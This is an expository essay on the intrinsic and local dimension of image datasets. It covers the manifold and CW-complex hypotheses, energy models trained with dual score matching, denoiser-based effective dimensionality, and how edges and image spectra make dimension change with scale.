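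For MNIST, the order of the digits by dimension is much better established than the dimension of any one digit. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated a dimension of 66 for the 1s and 152 for the 9s. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, followed much the same procedure and got 66 and 104. Both studies rank 1, 7 and 4 lowest, in that order, and 8 second highest. *Intrinsic dimension of quantum sampling data from nearest-neighbor Hamming distances* (2026) also finds a consistent ranking of the digits with two nearest-neighbour measures, although these put the dimension of MNIST as a whole at only 13 or 14.

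Kiani and colleagues estimate that the dimension of Fashion-MNIST classes ranges from 125 for sneakers to 596 for pullovers, in images of 784 pixels. A piece with 596 dimensions is hardly low-dimensional, so these estimates are stronger evidence that dimension varies than that it is small.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that under one standard definition (Hausdorff dimension) a union of several pieces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece. The nearest-neighbour average can instead fall between the dimensions of the pieces. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with BigGAN, varying all 120 of its input numbers, and another 64,000 varying only one. The estimates were 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two combined.

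They used this mixture to test whether a generator benefits from having its internal dimension set separately for each half. A model with internal dimensions of 22 and 3 did much better than one with 5 for both. On real datasets, however, matching the internal dimension to each class made no consistent difference. The FID improved from 76.9 to 74.5 on MNIST but worsened from 198.8 to 201.4 on CIFAR-10. Brown and colleagues attribute this to real classes differing by only a few dimensions or a few tens, which matters little when every class has hundreds or thousands fewer dimensions than the full pixel space.

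### Dimension and the difficulty of a class

If a class can vary in more ways, a classifier has more to learn about it. Brown and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with three classifiers and found that accuracy tended to be lower for classes with higher estimated dimension. The correlations were between −0.24 and −0.27, so dimension accounts for about 6 to 7% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

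They then trained one of the classifiers with more weight on errors in high-dimensional classes. Its accuracy rose from 61.38% to 61.77% over five runs, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.20 points. The gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance, although they call it significant because the error bars do not overlap. The correlation is better evidence, but it doesn't show that dimension causes the difficulty, since classes with more varied pictures may be harder for other reasons as well.

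### Dimension that changes within one piece

Treating classes as pieces makes more sense for digits than for photographs. If you film a cat, then slowly turn the camera towards a dog, every frame is a natural image, so the film connects the two classes. Collections like ImageNet contain few such frames because people usually point the camera at one thing. The set of all natural images may well be a single connected piece, in which case any variation in dimension would have to occur inside it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't cover this case.

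Wang and Wang (2024) propose in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie close to one or more CW complexes, which are shapes assembled from cells. Cells are points, curves, patches of surface, solid lumps and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and the edge of each cell consists of finitely many cells of lower dimension. A balloon on a string is an example, with a two-dimensional cell for the rubber, a one-dimensional cell for the string and points where the string begins and ends. In their proposal, cells of any dimension can hold a share of the images.

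The Y from Jones and Lanners is also a CW complex, made of three line segments and four points. It branches but keeps the same dimension throughout, whereas the balloon's dimension changes at the knot. Brown and colleagues' hypothesis rules out both shapes as single pieces, but Wang and Wang's allows both.

To show how such shapes can arise, Wang and Wang drew 50,000 pictures of a rectangle and a disc at 16 by 16 pixels. One number, t, sets the rectangle's size and position, and another, s, does the same for the disc. The pictures therefore form a connected set of at most two dimensions. But when the disc covers the rectangle, or the rectangle lies outside the frame, changing t does not alter the picture, so only one dimension is left. About 27% of the pictures had an estimated local dimension below 1.5, and when they projected the data onto a plane, these pictures formed dense curves running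 through a sparser sheet.

### An indicator of mixed dimensions

Photographs don't come with a list of parameters, so Wang and Wang needed a test that works on the images alone. For each image, let m be the inverse of its nearest-neighbour estimate. If all images lie on a d-dimensional manifold with a smooth density, m has mean 1/d. It averages k − 1 logarithms that each have variance 1/d², so its own variance is 1/((k − 1)d²). Wang and Wang define the indicator

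I_k = (k − 1) · Var(m) / (mean of m)²,

which is then about 1 whatever d is. If local dimension varies, Var(m) is larger and so is I_k. For example, if half the images had local dimension 20 and half had 25, I₁₀₀ would be about 2.2. The rectangle-and-disc pictures scored 17.25.

Wang and Wang list several reasons why dimension could vary between neighbouring images and test them on sets of 5,000 images. In the baseline, the digits 2 and 4 slide sideways independently.

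| Change to the baseline | I₁₀ | I₂₀ | I₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| A square that can hide the 4 | 2.33 | 4.57 | 21.2 |
| The 2 can slide out of the frame | 1.94 | 2.97 | 5.59 |
| A line of random brightness in half the pictures | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| Random shrinking, down to a quarter of the size | 1.57 | 2.11 | 3.44 |
| Random lighting from one side | 1.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 |

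They then tested single classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Every class scored above 1 at k = 20, 50 and 100, and MNIST was closer to 1 than the photographic datasets. The same number of random points on ellipsoids scored about 1, as the theory predicts.

However, a high score does not prove that the dimension changes. In the lighting experiment, each picture depends on two positions and one lighting value, and changing any of them changes the pixels. The dimension is therefore three everywhere, yet I₅₀ is 3.04. Shifting a digit in deep shadow changes the pixels so little that the pictures lie close to a lower-dimensional set. Wang and Wang count such near-drops as support for their view, but they are changes of dimension only at scales no finer than the distance to the k-th neighbour.

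That distance is large in the photographic tests. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 images, so k = 100 takes in a fifth of the class, while the derivation assumes that k is a tiny fraction of it. The ellipsoids show that a large neighbourhood alone doesn't raise the score, but their points are spread much more evenly than photographs probably are. Adding images to a class would bring the neighbours closer and help to show whether the distance is raising the score. If the score fell towards 1 as the class grew, that would count against Wang and Wang.

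### Badly drawn hands

In 2024, Wang and Wang used their hypothesis to explain why image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, with examples from OpenDalle V1.1, a 2023 diffusion model. A hand can vary in many ways, but it usually takes up a small part of the picture and is often partly hidden. Images with a clearly visible hand should therefore have a higher local dimension than similar images without one.

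Their argument concerns a sheet with a thread running through it, each holding a share of the images. When the noise is low, a noisy picture just off the thread most likely came from the thread, so the model has to predict a large correction back towards it. Elsewhere on the sheet, the correction along the sheet is close to zero. The two regions have comparable weight in training. A network with limited capacity therefore reduces its training error more by learning the thread, and neglects the directions in which only the sheet varies, such as the details of fingers.

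One test of the argument used pictures made of four handwritten digits. In half of the training set only one digit varied, and in the other half all four did. A diffusion model trained on both halves produced the simpler pictures, where only one digit varied, 55.84% of the time instead of 50%, as judged by a classifier that made no errors on held-out real pictures. Models trained on each half separately showed no such bias.

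Newer image generators draw hands correctly much more often. This fits the explanation, which depends on a limited training budget, but it fits any other explanation based on capacity or data equally well. The experiment with digits is better evidence, though the bias it found was modest.

### What the view predicts at fine scale

Brown et al. disagree with Wang and Wang about where dimension can change, but both accounts imply that each image has a definite local dimension in a small enough neighbourhood. Schulte and Rügamer make this explicit for separate manifolds, where the pointwise dimension is constant on each manifold but can differ between them.

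On a CW complex, how small a neighbourhood must be to give the correct local dimension depends on the distance to the next cell. Suppose a square sheet of side 1 holds 73% of the images, and a straight thread across it holds the other 27%. For an image on the sheet 0.02 away from the thread, every disc around it with a radius below 0.02 contains only sheet, so the estimated local dimension stays at exactly 2. Between radii of 0.04 and 0.08, most of the mass in the disc comes from the thread, and the estimate is about 1.3.

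This view would be in doubt if the estimated local dimension around a typical photograph kept changing in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, down to the smallest differences that the pixel values can record. We could not then assign that photograph a definite dimension. The estimate might still level off at some finer scale, but no measurement on stored images could show it.

The test calls for added noise, since the nearest neighbours of a photograph are too far away.

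## The case that dimension depends on both image and scale

Guth and colleagues trained a network to estimate how probable a picture is after any amount of added noise, and used it to measure the local dimension around individual greyscale ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Over a wide range of noise levels, some pictures had a local dimension near zero and others had one near 4,096, the number of pixels. The dimension around each picture also changed as the noise grew. If these measurements are right, no single dimension describes all natural images, or even one image at every noise level.

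### Learning how probable a picture is

Let p(y; t) be the probability density of noisy pictures when the noise has variance t = σ² per pixel. The network takes a noisy picture y and a noise variance t and estimates the energy U(y, t) = −log p(y; t), so low energy means high probability. A density has to add up to 1 over pixel space. If a network outputs a number for every picture, you have to divide by the total over all 4,096 dimensions to get a density, and nobody can compute that total.

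Diffusion models avoid this problem because they need only the gradient of U, the list of 4,096 numbers that gives the rate at which U changes with each pixel. Adding a constant to U leaves the gradient as it was. The gradient also has a simple formula:

∇U(y, t) = average of (y − x)/t,

where the average runs over the clean pictures x that could have led to y, each weighted by its probability given y. To train the network, you take a photograph x, add noise to get y, and penalise the squared difference between the network's gradient and (y − x)/t. The penalty is smallest when the network outputs the average, so nobody has to calculate the average directly. This first objective amounts to denoising, because y − t∇U is the optimal denoiser's estimate of the clean picture.

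Gradients are not enough to compare the energies of two images that lie far apart. Guth and colleagues show this with an artificial distribution in 1,000 dimensions. Half of its points come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and half from one with a standard deviation of 4. In so many dimensions, nearly all the points of the first Gaussian lie about 32 from the centre and nearly all those of the second about 126, with almost nothing in between. Comparing the energies of these two shells requires adding up the gradient along a path between them, where there are almost no data. When they trained a small network on 100,000 points with the first objective alone, its gradients were accurate on both shells but the energy difference between them was wrong. The error depends on the random weights at the start of training. Adding a constant to the energy can't correct it, because that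 shifts the energy of both shells by the same amount.

Noise offers another way across. As the noise grows, the two shells blur until they merge, so you can get from one to the other by raising the noise, crossing over and lowering it again. There are data along the whole of this route, but to use it you need to know how the energy changes with t as well as with y. This rate is also an average over the clean pictures that could have led to y:

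∂U/∂t = average of [D/(2t) − |y − x|²/(2t²)].

The formula comes from the Gaussian density of the noise that carries x to y, (2πt)^(−D/2) · exp(−|y − x|²/(2t)). The expression in brackets is the derivative of this density's negative logarithm with respect to t. The second objective penalises the squared difference between this expression and the rate at which the network's energy changes with t. Together, the two objectives are called dual score matching, and they recovered the true energy on the two shells. *Spatiotemporal Energy Consistency Enables Reliable Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics from Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of objectives for simulated molecules, because even perfect gradients determine the energy only up to a constant at each noise level.

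Training on both objectives leaves one constant unknown, which is the same for every picture and every noise level. At the highest noise variance, t = 1,000, the noise is much stronger than the photographs, so the noisy pictures almost exactly follow a Gaussian distribution with average energy (D/2) · log(2πet). Guth and colleagues shift the network's output so that its average there matches this value, which fixes the constant for every other noise level, including zero.

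The network is a modified denoiser, a U-Net that takes in the noisy picture y and returns another picture s. The energy is half the sum of the products of their corresponding pixels. If s scales in proportion to y and is the gradient of some function, the gradient of the energy is s, so the modified network keeps the denoiser's inductive bias. It removed noise slightly better than an ordinary denoiser of the same design, except at the lowest noise levels.

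There is no proof that a low value of the combined objective guarantees an accurate energy. Guth and colleagues conjecture that a result of this kind holds, but even if it does, the energy could still be inaccurate far from the data. The evidence for trusting the network therefore comes from experiments.

### Agreement between models trained on separate pictures

In the main experiment of this kind, the separate-halves test, Guth and colleagues found that two models trained on different sets of 100,000 colour pictures gave nearly identical log probabilities. Agreement improved gradually as the training sets grew, and it required more data for high-probability pictures than for others.

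They express log probability in decibels per dimension, which is 10 · log₁₀ p(x) divided by D. With D = 4096, a picture that scores 10 decibels per dimension higher than another has 10^4096 times its density. From the disagreement between models trained on 100,000 pictures, they estimate the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension. Photographs typically differ from one another by about 10, so the models rank pictures reliably.

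An error of 0.1 is still a factor of 10^41 in density. Estimating how common a type of picture is to within 10% would require an error of about 0.0002, so the model can't be used to determine whether pictures of dogs are more common than pictures of cats. But it does show that density is far lower around a picture of gravel than around a picture of a bird against the sky, which is the kind of difference that matters for dimension.

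The two networks may share a bias. The test is also limited because the dimension measurements come from a separate model trained on greyscale pictures, and Guth and colleagues do not report testing dimension with separate halves of the data.

### Photographs differ enormously in probability

The 50,000 greyscale test photographs had an average log probability of 11.4 decibels per dimension. The values ranged from about 2.5 to about 37, a span of 34.4, so the density at the most probable photograph is about 10^14,000 times the density at the least probable one. A picture of random static scored about −1.4, and a uniform mid-grey picture scored 47.5.

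A collection of 50,000 pictures can contain some of the improbable ones because the share of photographs of a given type equals their density multiplied by the volume they occupy. Suppose half of all pictures fill a small cube evenly and the other half evenly fill a cube with sides twice as long. In 4,096 dimensions, the larger cube has 2^4096, or about 10^1233, times the volume of the smaller one. Its density is lower by the same factor, so a picture drawn at random is equally likely to come from either. A span of 34.4 decibels per dimension corresponds to cubes whose sides differ by a factor of about 2,750. Since photographs from both extremes appear in the collection, the differences in volume must almost exactly cancel the differences in density.

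Simple models of images predict a much narrower spread of log probabilities. If the log probability is a sum of many independent contributions, the law of large numbers keeps its value per dimension close to the average. The standard deviation of the log probability is about 0.05 decibels per dimension for any Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, but about 4 for photographs. The log probabilities of photographs have a long tail of highly probable images and closely follow a Gumbel distribution, which is known from the study of maxima. Guth and colleagues have no explanation for this match.

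The most probable photographs show small objects on blank backgrounds, often white, and the least probable are full of dense texture. Changing a picture's brightness hardly affected its log probability, but raising its contrast lowered it. A simple measure of sparsity also explained much of the variation in log probability. Sparsity is high when a picture is decomposed into localised patterns of different sizes and a few of them account for most of its content. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found a similar pattern in ordinary diffusion models at higher resolution. The highest-density pictures were blurry or cartoon-like, although the training data contained no cartoons, and density estimates correlated with compressed file size.

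Pixel rounding affects the top of this range. All the pictures that round to the same stored picture form a cube with sides of 1/256. The probability of that cube can't exceed 1, so the average density inside it can't exceed 256^4096, which is 24.1 decibels per dimension. According to the fitted Gumbel curve, about 1% of photographs score higher than this. Their density must peak within a region smaller than one brightness step, so their exact scores reflect how the network treats rounded data. Cutting the range off at 24.1 would still leave a span of more than 21 decibels per dimension.

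The effect of contrast also bears on Brown and colleagues' proposal that photographs lie on separate pieces. If you fade a photograph to uniform grey, its probability density rises, and you can then fade in any other photograph. Any two photographs are therefore connected by a path along which the density never falls below that of the less probable one. Direct blends of two photographs usually have much lower density. For pictures of medium or high density, the log density dropped sharply even when the blend contained only a little of the second picture. Two dense textures were an exception, because their blend is another dense texture with slightly lower contrast.

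### Two definitions of effective dimensionality

The first definition uses the denoiser. Take a clean picture x, add noise of variance t many times over, and let the optimal denoiser estimate x each time. The effective dimensionality of x at that noise level is

d_eff(x, t) = (average squared error) / t.

The second uses the energy. Average U(y, t) over the same noisy versions of x, and see how fast this average rises as t grows:

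d_eff(x, t) = D − (rate of change of the average energy with ½ log t).

To see why the two agree, suppose that clean pictures fill a flat d-dimensional subspace evenly. The noise has D independent components, each with an average square of t, and we can choose axes so that d of them are parallel to the subspace and D − d are perpendicular to it. As with a surface at low noise, the optimal denoiser removes the perpendicular noise and leaves the parallel noise. The remaining squared error averages td, and dividing by t gives d.

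Now take the energy. The density at a noisy picture y is ρ · (2πt)^(−(D−d)/2) · exp(−|n|²/(2t)), where ρ is the density along the subspace and n is the noise across it. The energy is therefore

U(y, t) = −log ρ + (D − d) · ½ log(2πt) + |n|²/(2t).

Since |n|² averages (D − d)t, the last term averages (D − d)/2 at every noise level. Only the middle term changes with t, and it rises by D − d for every unit of ½ log t. Subtracting that rise from D gives d again. For a plane in three-dimensional space, the denoiser leaves two of the three noise components in place. The average energy rises by 1 for every unit of ½ log t, so both definitions give 2.

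The two definitions agree for any distribution. Guth and colleagues prove this from the fact that noise spreads probability in the same way that heat spreads through a solid. If Δ stands for the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels, then ∂p/∂t = ½Δp. In terms of energy, this becomes

∂U/∂t = ½ΔU − ½|∇U|².

The noisy versions of x also spread out as t grows, which adds another ½ΔU to the rate at which their average energy changes with t. This rate, R, is therefore the average of ΔU − ½|∇U|². The denoiser estimates x as y − t∇U. Expanding the squared distance between this estimate and x, then using Stein's lemma (a standard identity for Gaussian noise), gives an average of tD − 2t²R. Dividing by t gives D − 2tR, where 2tR is the rate at which the average energy changes with ½ log t.

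This result connects two lines of earlier work. As t shrinks to zero, the second definition gives the dimension that *LIDL* estimates from densities, and the first, averaged over all pictures, gives the MMSE (minimum mean squared error) dimension of information theory. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) defines the MMSE dimension as the limit of the ratio of error to noise variance, and gives an example where the limit doesn't exist because the ratio keeps oscillating between about 0.62 and 0.64 as the noise falls. Keeping t in the definition avoids this problem, because the ratio at a given noise level exists whenever the error is finite.

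### The denoiser's Jacobian

The average error also has a simple connection to the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix that shows how much each output pixel changes when you change each input pixel. The trace of this matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, use the identity

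average squared error = t · (average trace of the optimal denoiser's Jacobian),

where the averages run over all pictures as well as over the noise. The average effective dimensionality is therefore the average trace. On the flat subspace, the denoiser keeps d directions unchanged and deletes the rest, so the Jacobian has d eigenvalues of 1 and D − d eigenvalues of 0, and its trace is d.

For most distributions, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the data are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in three directions. The optimal denoiser multiplies each direction by s²/(s² + t), where s is the standard deviation in that direction. At a noise level of t = 0.01, the factors are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, which add up to 1.5. The denoiser keeps almost all of the first direction, half of the second and almost none of the third, so an effective dimensionality of 1.5 describes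 it fairly well.

The identity holds on average, but not necessarily for a single picture. In the second direction of this example, a picture exactly at the mean contributes 0.25 to the effective dimensionality, a picture one standard deviation away contributes 0.5, and a picture three standard deviations away contributes 2.5. The last value is so large because the denoiser pulls the picture strongly towards the mean, and the resulting error counts as dimension. An unusual picture can therefore have more effective dimensions than there are directions. For a single picture, effective dimensionality measures the denoiser's error, which equals a count of directions only when the density is nearly even along the surface.

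Similar measures had already shown that dimension falls as noise grows. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) summed the squared singular values of the denoiser's Jacobian and found that the total fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the noise level. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) interprets the directions that a denoiser keeps as a tangent plane to a manifold of images, with the planes for high noise lying inside those for low noise.

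### What the measurements show

At high noise, every image has an effective dimensionality near zero, because all photographs fit in a limited region that looks like a point from far enough away. As the noise falls, the dimension rises, apart from a brief dip, until it reaches 4,096. The noise level at which it rises varies greatly between images. At each noise level between t = 10⁻⁹ and t = 10⁻², Guth and colleagues found almost the whole range of dimensions. Sparse, high-probability images still had low-dimensional neighbourhoods at quite low noise, while dense textures had nearly full-dimensional neighbourhoods at quite high noise. These noise levels correspond to distances from about 0.002, far less than one brightness step per pixel, to about 6.4, or roughly 26 steps per pixel.

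The link between high probability and low dimension is partly arithmetic. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) relates the log probability of a picture to the denoising error around it, summed over all noise levels. It follows that the difference between two pictures' log probabilities equals the area between their dimension curves, plotted against ½ log t. If one picture had dimension 0 and another had dimension 4,096 from t = 10⁻⁹ to t = 10⁻², the first would have a log probability 35 decibels per dimension higher. The measured range is 34.4 decibels per dimension. The wide ranges of probability and dimension are therefore the same finding, and neither is independent evidence for the other.

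Guth and colleagues report their network's denoising errors on 64 by 64 colour images, which have 12,288 pixel values. Dividing each error by the noise variance gives the average effective dimensionality.

| Noise variance t | Noise in brightness steps | Error as a share of the noise | Average effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.26 | 90% | 11,100 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 | 60% | 7,300 |
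| 10⁻³ | 8 | 27% | 3,300 |
| 0.03 | 46 | 7.9% | 970 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.3% | 160 |

An average colour photograph has about 3,300 effective dimensions when the noise is eight brightness steps per pixel, which is visible but leaves the picture easy to recognise. The average drops to 43, Pope and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimate for ImageNet, only when the noise is stronger than the whole range from black to white. Pope and colleagues used larger pictures and a different measure, so their estimate need not match these averages, but the average is well above a few dozen at every noise level that leaves a picture recognisable.

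These figures are upper limits, and so is the average dimension of individual pictures over the test set, because no network can have a lower average error than the optimal denoiser. If the network misses some structure in photographs, it removes less noise than it could, and the estimated dimension is too high by an unknown amount.

Pixel rounding is a more serious problem at low noise. Guth and colleagues note that it limits the resolution of the data to about t = 10⁻⁵, and suggest that it may explain the dip in dimension at low noise. At t = 10⁻⁷, the noise is about a twelfth of a brightness step for pictures with 256 brightness levels, so an ideal denoiser could round each pixel to the nearest level and almost never be wrong. Every photograph would then have an effective dimensionality of practically zero. The network's estimate instead returns to 4,096 as the noise falls, because its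 density is smooth and above zero everywhere by construction. *LIDL* describes the same effect with a particle whose position an instrument records on a fine grid. The data have dimension zero at the scale of the grid, two at the scale of the measurement errors, and one at larger scales, where they follow the particle's track.

Much of the range in which dimensions coexist therefore lies below the precision of the data. The part above it runs from about t = 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², a factor of about 30 in distance, and still includes almost the whole range of dimensions. The argument depends mainly on this part. The second limit that Guth and colleagues mention matters less. They did not train the network on noise below t = 10⁻⁹, so its output there reflects only its inductive bias.

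The results are hard to reconcile with a single manifold of a few dozen dimensions. They fit better with several pieces of different dimension, because dimension varies between pictures, but then each picture's dimension should settle at a definite value as the noise falls. The curves settle only at 4,096, which the network would reach whatever the photographs were like. Rounding hides what happens below about t = 10⁻⁵, so the measurements can't rule out that the dimensions settle at a finer scale.

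Guth and colleagues conclude that their results challenge simple interpretations of the manifold hypothesis, and that the dimensions are too high to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. Sampling ten points along each dimension would take 10^160 pictures even for the 160 dimensions in the last row of the table, yet two models trained on 100,000 pictures each agreed. The researchers infer that the density of photographs has another geometrical regularity that nobody has yet described.

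### Extending the method to coloured noise

Adding white noise, which is equally strong in every direction, shows how many dimensions there are around a picture but not which directions they are. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, including Guth and Simoncelli, 2026) extends dual score matching to coloured noise, whose strength can vary between pixels or spatial frequencies. The network takes a noisy picture and the noise's covariance matrix, which describes the strength of the noise in every direction. The second objective fits the rate at which the energy changes with each entry of this matrix.

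The model was built to restore damaged pictures. Hiding part of a photograph is equivalent to adding enormous noise to the hidden pixels, and blurring a photograph is equivalent to adding strong noise at high frequencies. One network can therefore handle many kinds of damage and give a normalised probability for each possible repair.

One of their experiments also supports the need for the second objective. They added noise to a square in the middle of an image, then estimated the square's size and the noise strength by finding the values that made the noisy image most probable under the network. The estimates closely matched the true values. A network trained without the second objective failed because its energies for different kinds of noise were not comparable.

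Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that such a model could estimate the tangent space and curvature around individual pictures, but they have not yet done so. Noise lowers the density much more across a surface than along it, so varying the noise one direction at a time would distinguish normal directions from tangent ones. Their current network handles only noise that is independent between pixels or between frequencies, and a photograph's tangent directions are unlikely to line up with individual pixels or frequencies. They restricted the noise in this way because a general covariance matrix for a 64 by 64 picture has about 8.4 million separate entries.

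## Why dimension changes with scale: edges, spectra, texture and pixel noise

A thin strip changes dimension with distance because of its thickness. Several ordinary features of photographs have a similar effect: objects have sharp edges, fine detail is fainter than coarse detail, some regions are rougher than others, and cameras add noise. Each feature is easiest to understand in an artificial family of pictures simple enough for calculation.

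### A moving edge

Take a one-dimensional picture, a line of length 1 that is black to the left of position s and white to the right. One number, s, describes every picture in this family. Moving the edge from s to s′ changes the picture between the two positions and nowhere else. The distance between the two pictures, the square root of the summed squared differences, is therefore

distance = √|s − s′|.

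The pictures within radius r of a given one are those whose edge lies within r² of its edge, on either side. If all positions are equally likely, M(r) = 2r². Doubling the radius quadruples the mass, so the local dimension is 2, however small the radius.

A one-parameter family can have dimension 2 because its curve never runs straight. Moving the edge from 0.50 to 0.51 changes one stretch of the line, and moving it to 0.52 changes the next. The two changes do not overlap, so they are at right angles in the space of pictures. Each step has length 0.1, but together they move the picture only 0.14 from where it started. Successive steps a million times smaller are also at right angles.

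In *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, Donoho and Grimes (2005) analysed images of a disk sliding across a plain background. For small shifts, the distance between two images again grows as the square root of the shift. If you divide a slide into n equal steps, each step has a length proportional to 1/√n, so the total length grows as √n. Every path between two positions is therefore infinitely long. The disk's position has two coordinates, but the local dimension is 4, because images within distance r of a given image correspond to shifts of up to about r², which cover an area proportional to r⁴.

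Such a family has no tangent space, because the direction from one image to a nearby one does not converge as the step between them shrinks. Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, fitted planes to neighbourhoods of different sizes around one image of the disk. The planes for neighbourhoods of size 1/4 and 1/8 were about 30° apart.

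Blurring the images restores the tangent space. If you blur the step edge with a Gaussian of width a, moving it slightly changes the picture by a small bump of width a, centred on the edge. The bump gives the tangent direction. The angle between the bumps for two blur widths, a and b, satisfies

cos(angle) = √(2ab/(a² + b²)).

Wakin and colleagues proved that the angles between tangent planes of the blurred disk images approach those given by this formula as the blur shrinks. The formula predicts that halving the blur turns the plane by 26.6°, and they measured 26.4° between blur widths of 1/8 and 1/16. It predicts a turn of 64° for a tenfold reduction and 82° for a hundredfold reduction. A tangent plane found at a coarse scale is therefore almost useless at a much finer one.

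The number of parameters is still meaningful in such a family. Donoho and Grimes showed that paths through the blurred images have finite length. As the blur shrinks, these lengths grow without limit, but the ratio between any two converges. For the disk, this limit equals the ratio of the distances the disk has moved, so the images still contain an ordinary two-dimensional map of its positions.

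### What pixels do to the edge

Suppose a camera samples the line with pixels of width h, each recording the average brightness across its width. Moving the edge by a small amount δ inside one pixel changes that pixel's value by δ/h and moves the picture a distance of δ/√h. This distance is proportional to δ, so the local dimension is 1. Moving the edge by a whole pixel moves the picture by √h, and over longer distances the square-root rule returns. The dimension therefore falls from 2 to 1 below a radius of about √h. The curve now runs along the edges of a cube that has one axis per pixel, and turns a right angle at every corner.

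A vertical edge runs from top to bottom of a 64 by 64 picture, with black on one side and white on the other. Shifting the edge by one pixel changes 64 pixel values by 1, which moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 8 in pixel space. The table is based on the assumptions that the edge starts in the middle, on the boundary between two columns, and that every position is equally likely.

| Radius r | Largest shift within r (pixels) | Share of the family within r | Local dimension between r and 2r |
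|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.1% | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 12.5% | 2 |

This effect can inflate nearest-neighbour estimates. For example, a set of 64 by 64 pictures might each contain twenty short edges, with each edge sliding independently within its own three rows. Even among a million random pictures of this kind, the closest match to a typical picture has its edges about seven pixels out of place on average. At that distance each edge adds about two to the estimated dimension, so an otherwise accurate estimator would give a value near 40, although twenty numbers describe each picture.

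The answer for the same edges is different with added noise. Noise of size σ per pixel moves a 64 by 64 picture by 64σ in total, but only by about σ along any one direction. Shifting an edge by one pixel moves the picture by c√L, where L is the edge's length in pixels and c is the brightness difference across it, so noise can hide which pixel the edge is in only if σ is about as large as c√L. For an edge of 16 pixels with a brightness difference of 0.3, σ would have to be 1.2, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

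An experiment by Wakin and colleagues supports this. They added noise with a standard deviation of twice the brightness range (variance 4) to each pixel of a 256 by 256 picture of a disk. Their method still located the disk to within 0.13 of a pixel in one direction and 0.28 in the other. In photographs that are still recognisable through the noise, most edges are therefore effectively one-dimensional for a denoiser.

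As noise falls, more of an edge's shape becomes measurable. Over a stretch of ℓ pixels, a contour with a steady gentle curvature departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to ℓ², and the picture changes in proportion to ℓ² · √ℓ. A denoiser can detect the bend once the change in the picture exceeds √t, where t is the noise variance. The shortest stretch with a detectable bend therefore has a length proportional to t^(1/5), and the number of such stretches along a contour grows as t^(−1/5). If t falls by a factor of 1,000, the number of measurable details grows only about fourfold. Pictures of a few smooth outlines on a blank background should therefore keep a low dimension down to quite low noise, as the sparse photographs did in the measurements by Guth and colleagues.

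Edges can also appear and disappear as an object turns. Wakin and colleagues studied images of a cube seen face-on and then rotated slightly. Rotating it around the line of sight changes the image smoothly, but tipping it forward reveals a different face from tipping it back, and turning it left reveals a different face from turning it right. Even after blurring, the images near the face-on view spread in five tangent directions, compared with four near a view of two faces and three near a view of three faces. Any one small rotation uses only three of the five directions, so the number of images within a radius r still grows as r³, which gives a dimension of three, whereas a method that fits a flat space to the neighbours would give five.

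### The spectrum of photographs

Dimension can also change with scale in data that have no edges, curves or gaps. The simplest example is a Gaussian distribution with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on in different directions. Its average effective dimensionality is the sum of

λ/(λ + t)

over all directions. The Gaussian with variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 had 1.5 effective dimensions at t = 0.01. At other noise levels, the sums are:

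| Noise variance t | First direction | Second direction | Third direction | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.99 |

This cloud is a solid three-dimensional object, but it looks like a line at t = 0.1 and like a sheet at t = 0.001.

Photographs have thousands of such directions. You can write any picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The spectrum gives the variance of each pattern's strength. Ruderman and Bialek (1993), in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found that photographs taken in the woods are scale-invariant, which means that their statistics stay the same when you zoom in or out. Exact scale invariance implies that the variance falls as 1/f², where f is the number of waves across the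 picture. The number of patterns with a frequency below f grows as f², so the k-th strongest pattern has a variance of roughly C/k, for some constant C. For D patterns, the formula for the Gaussian then gives

effective dimensionality ≈ (C/t) · ln(1 + Dt/C).

About C/t patterns have a variance above the noise variance t, so each tenfold fall in t raises their number roughly tenfold, until all the patterns are included. This is much faster than the growth in detail along a smooth contour.

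We can compare the Gaussian figures with the denoising errors that Guth and colleagues report for colour photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the three colour channels are identical, there are 4,096 patterns and C is about 86. Real colour variation would raise the Gaussian figures.

| Noise variance t | Gaussian with a 1/f² spectrum | Measured average for photographs |
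|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 160 |
| 0.03 | 2,500 | 970 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 3,300 |

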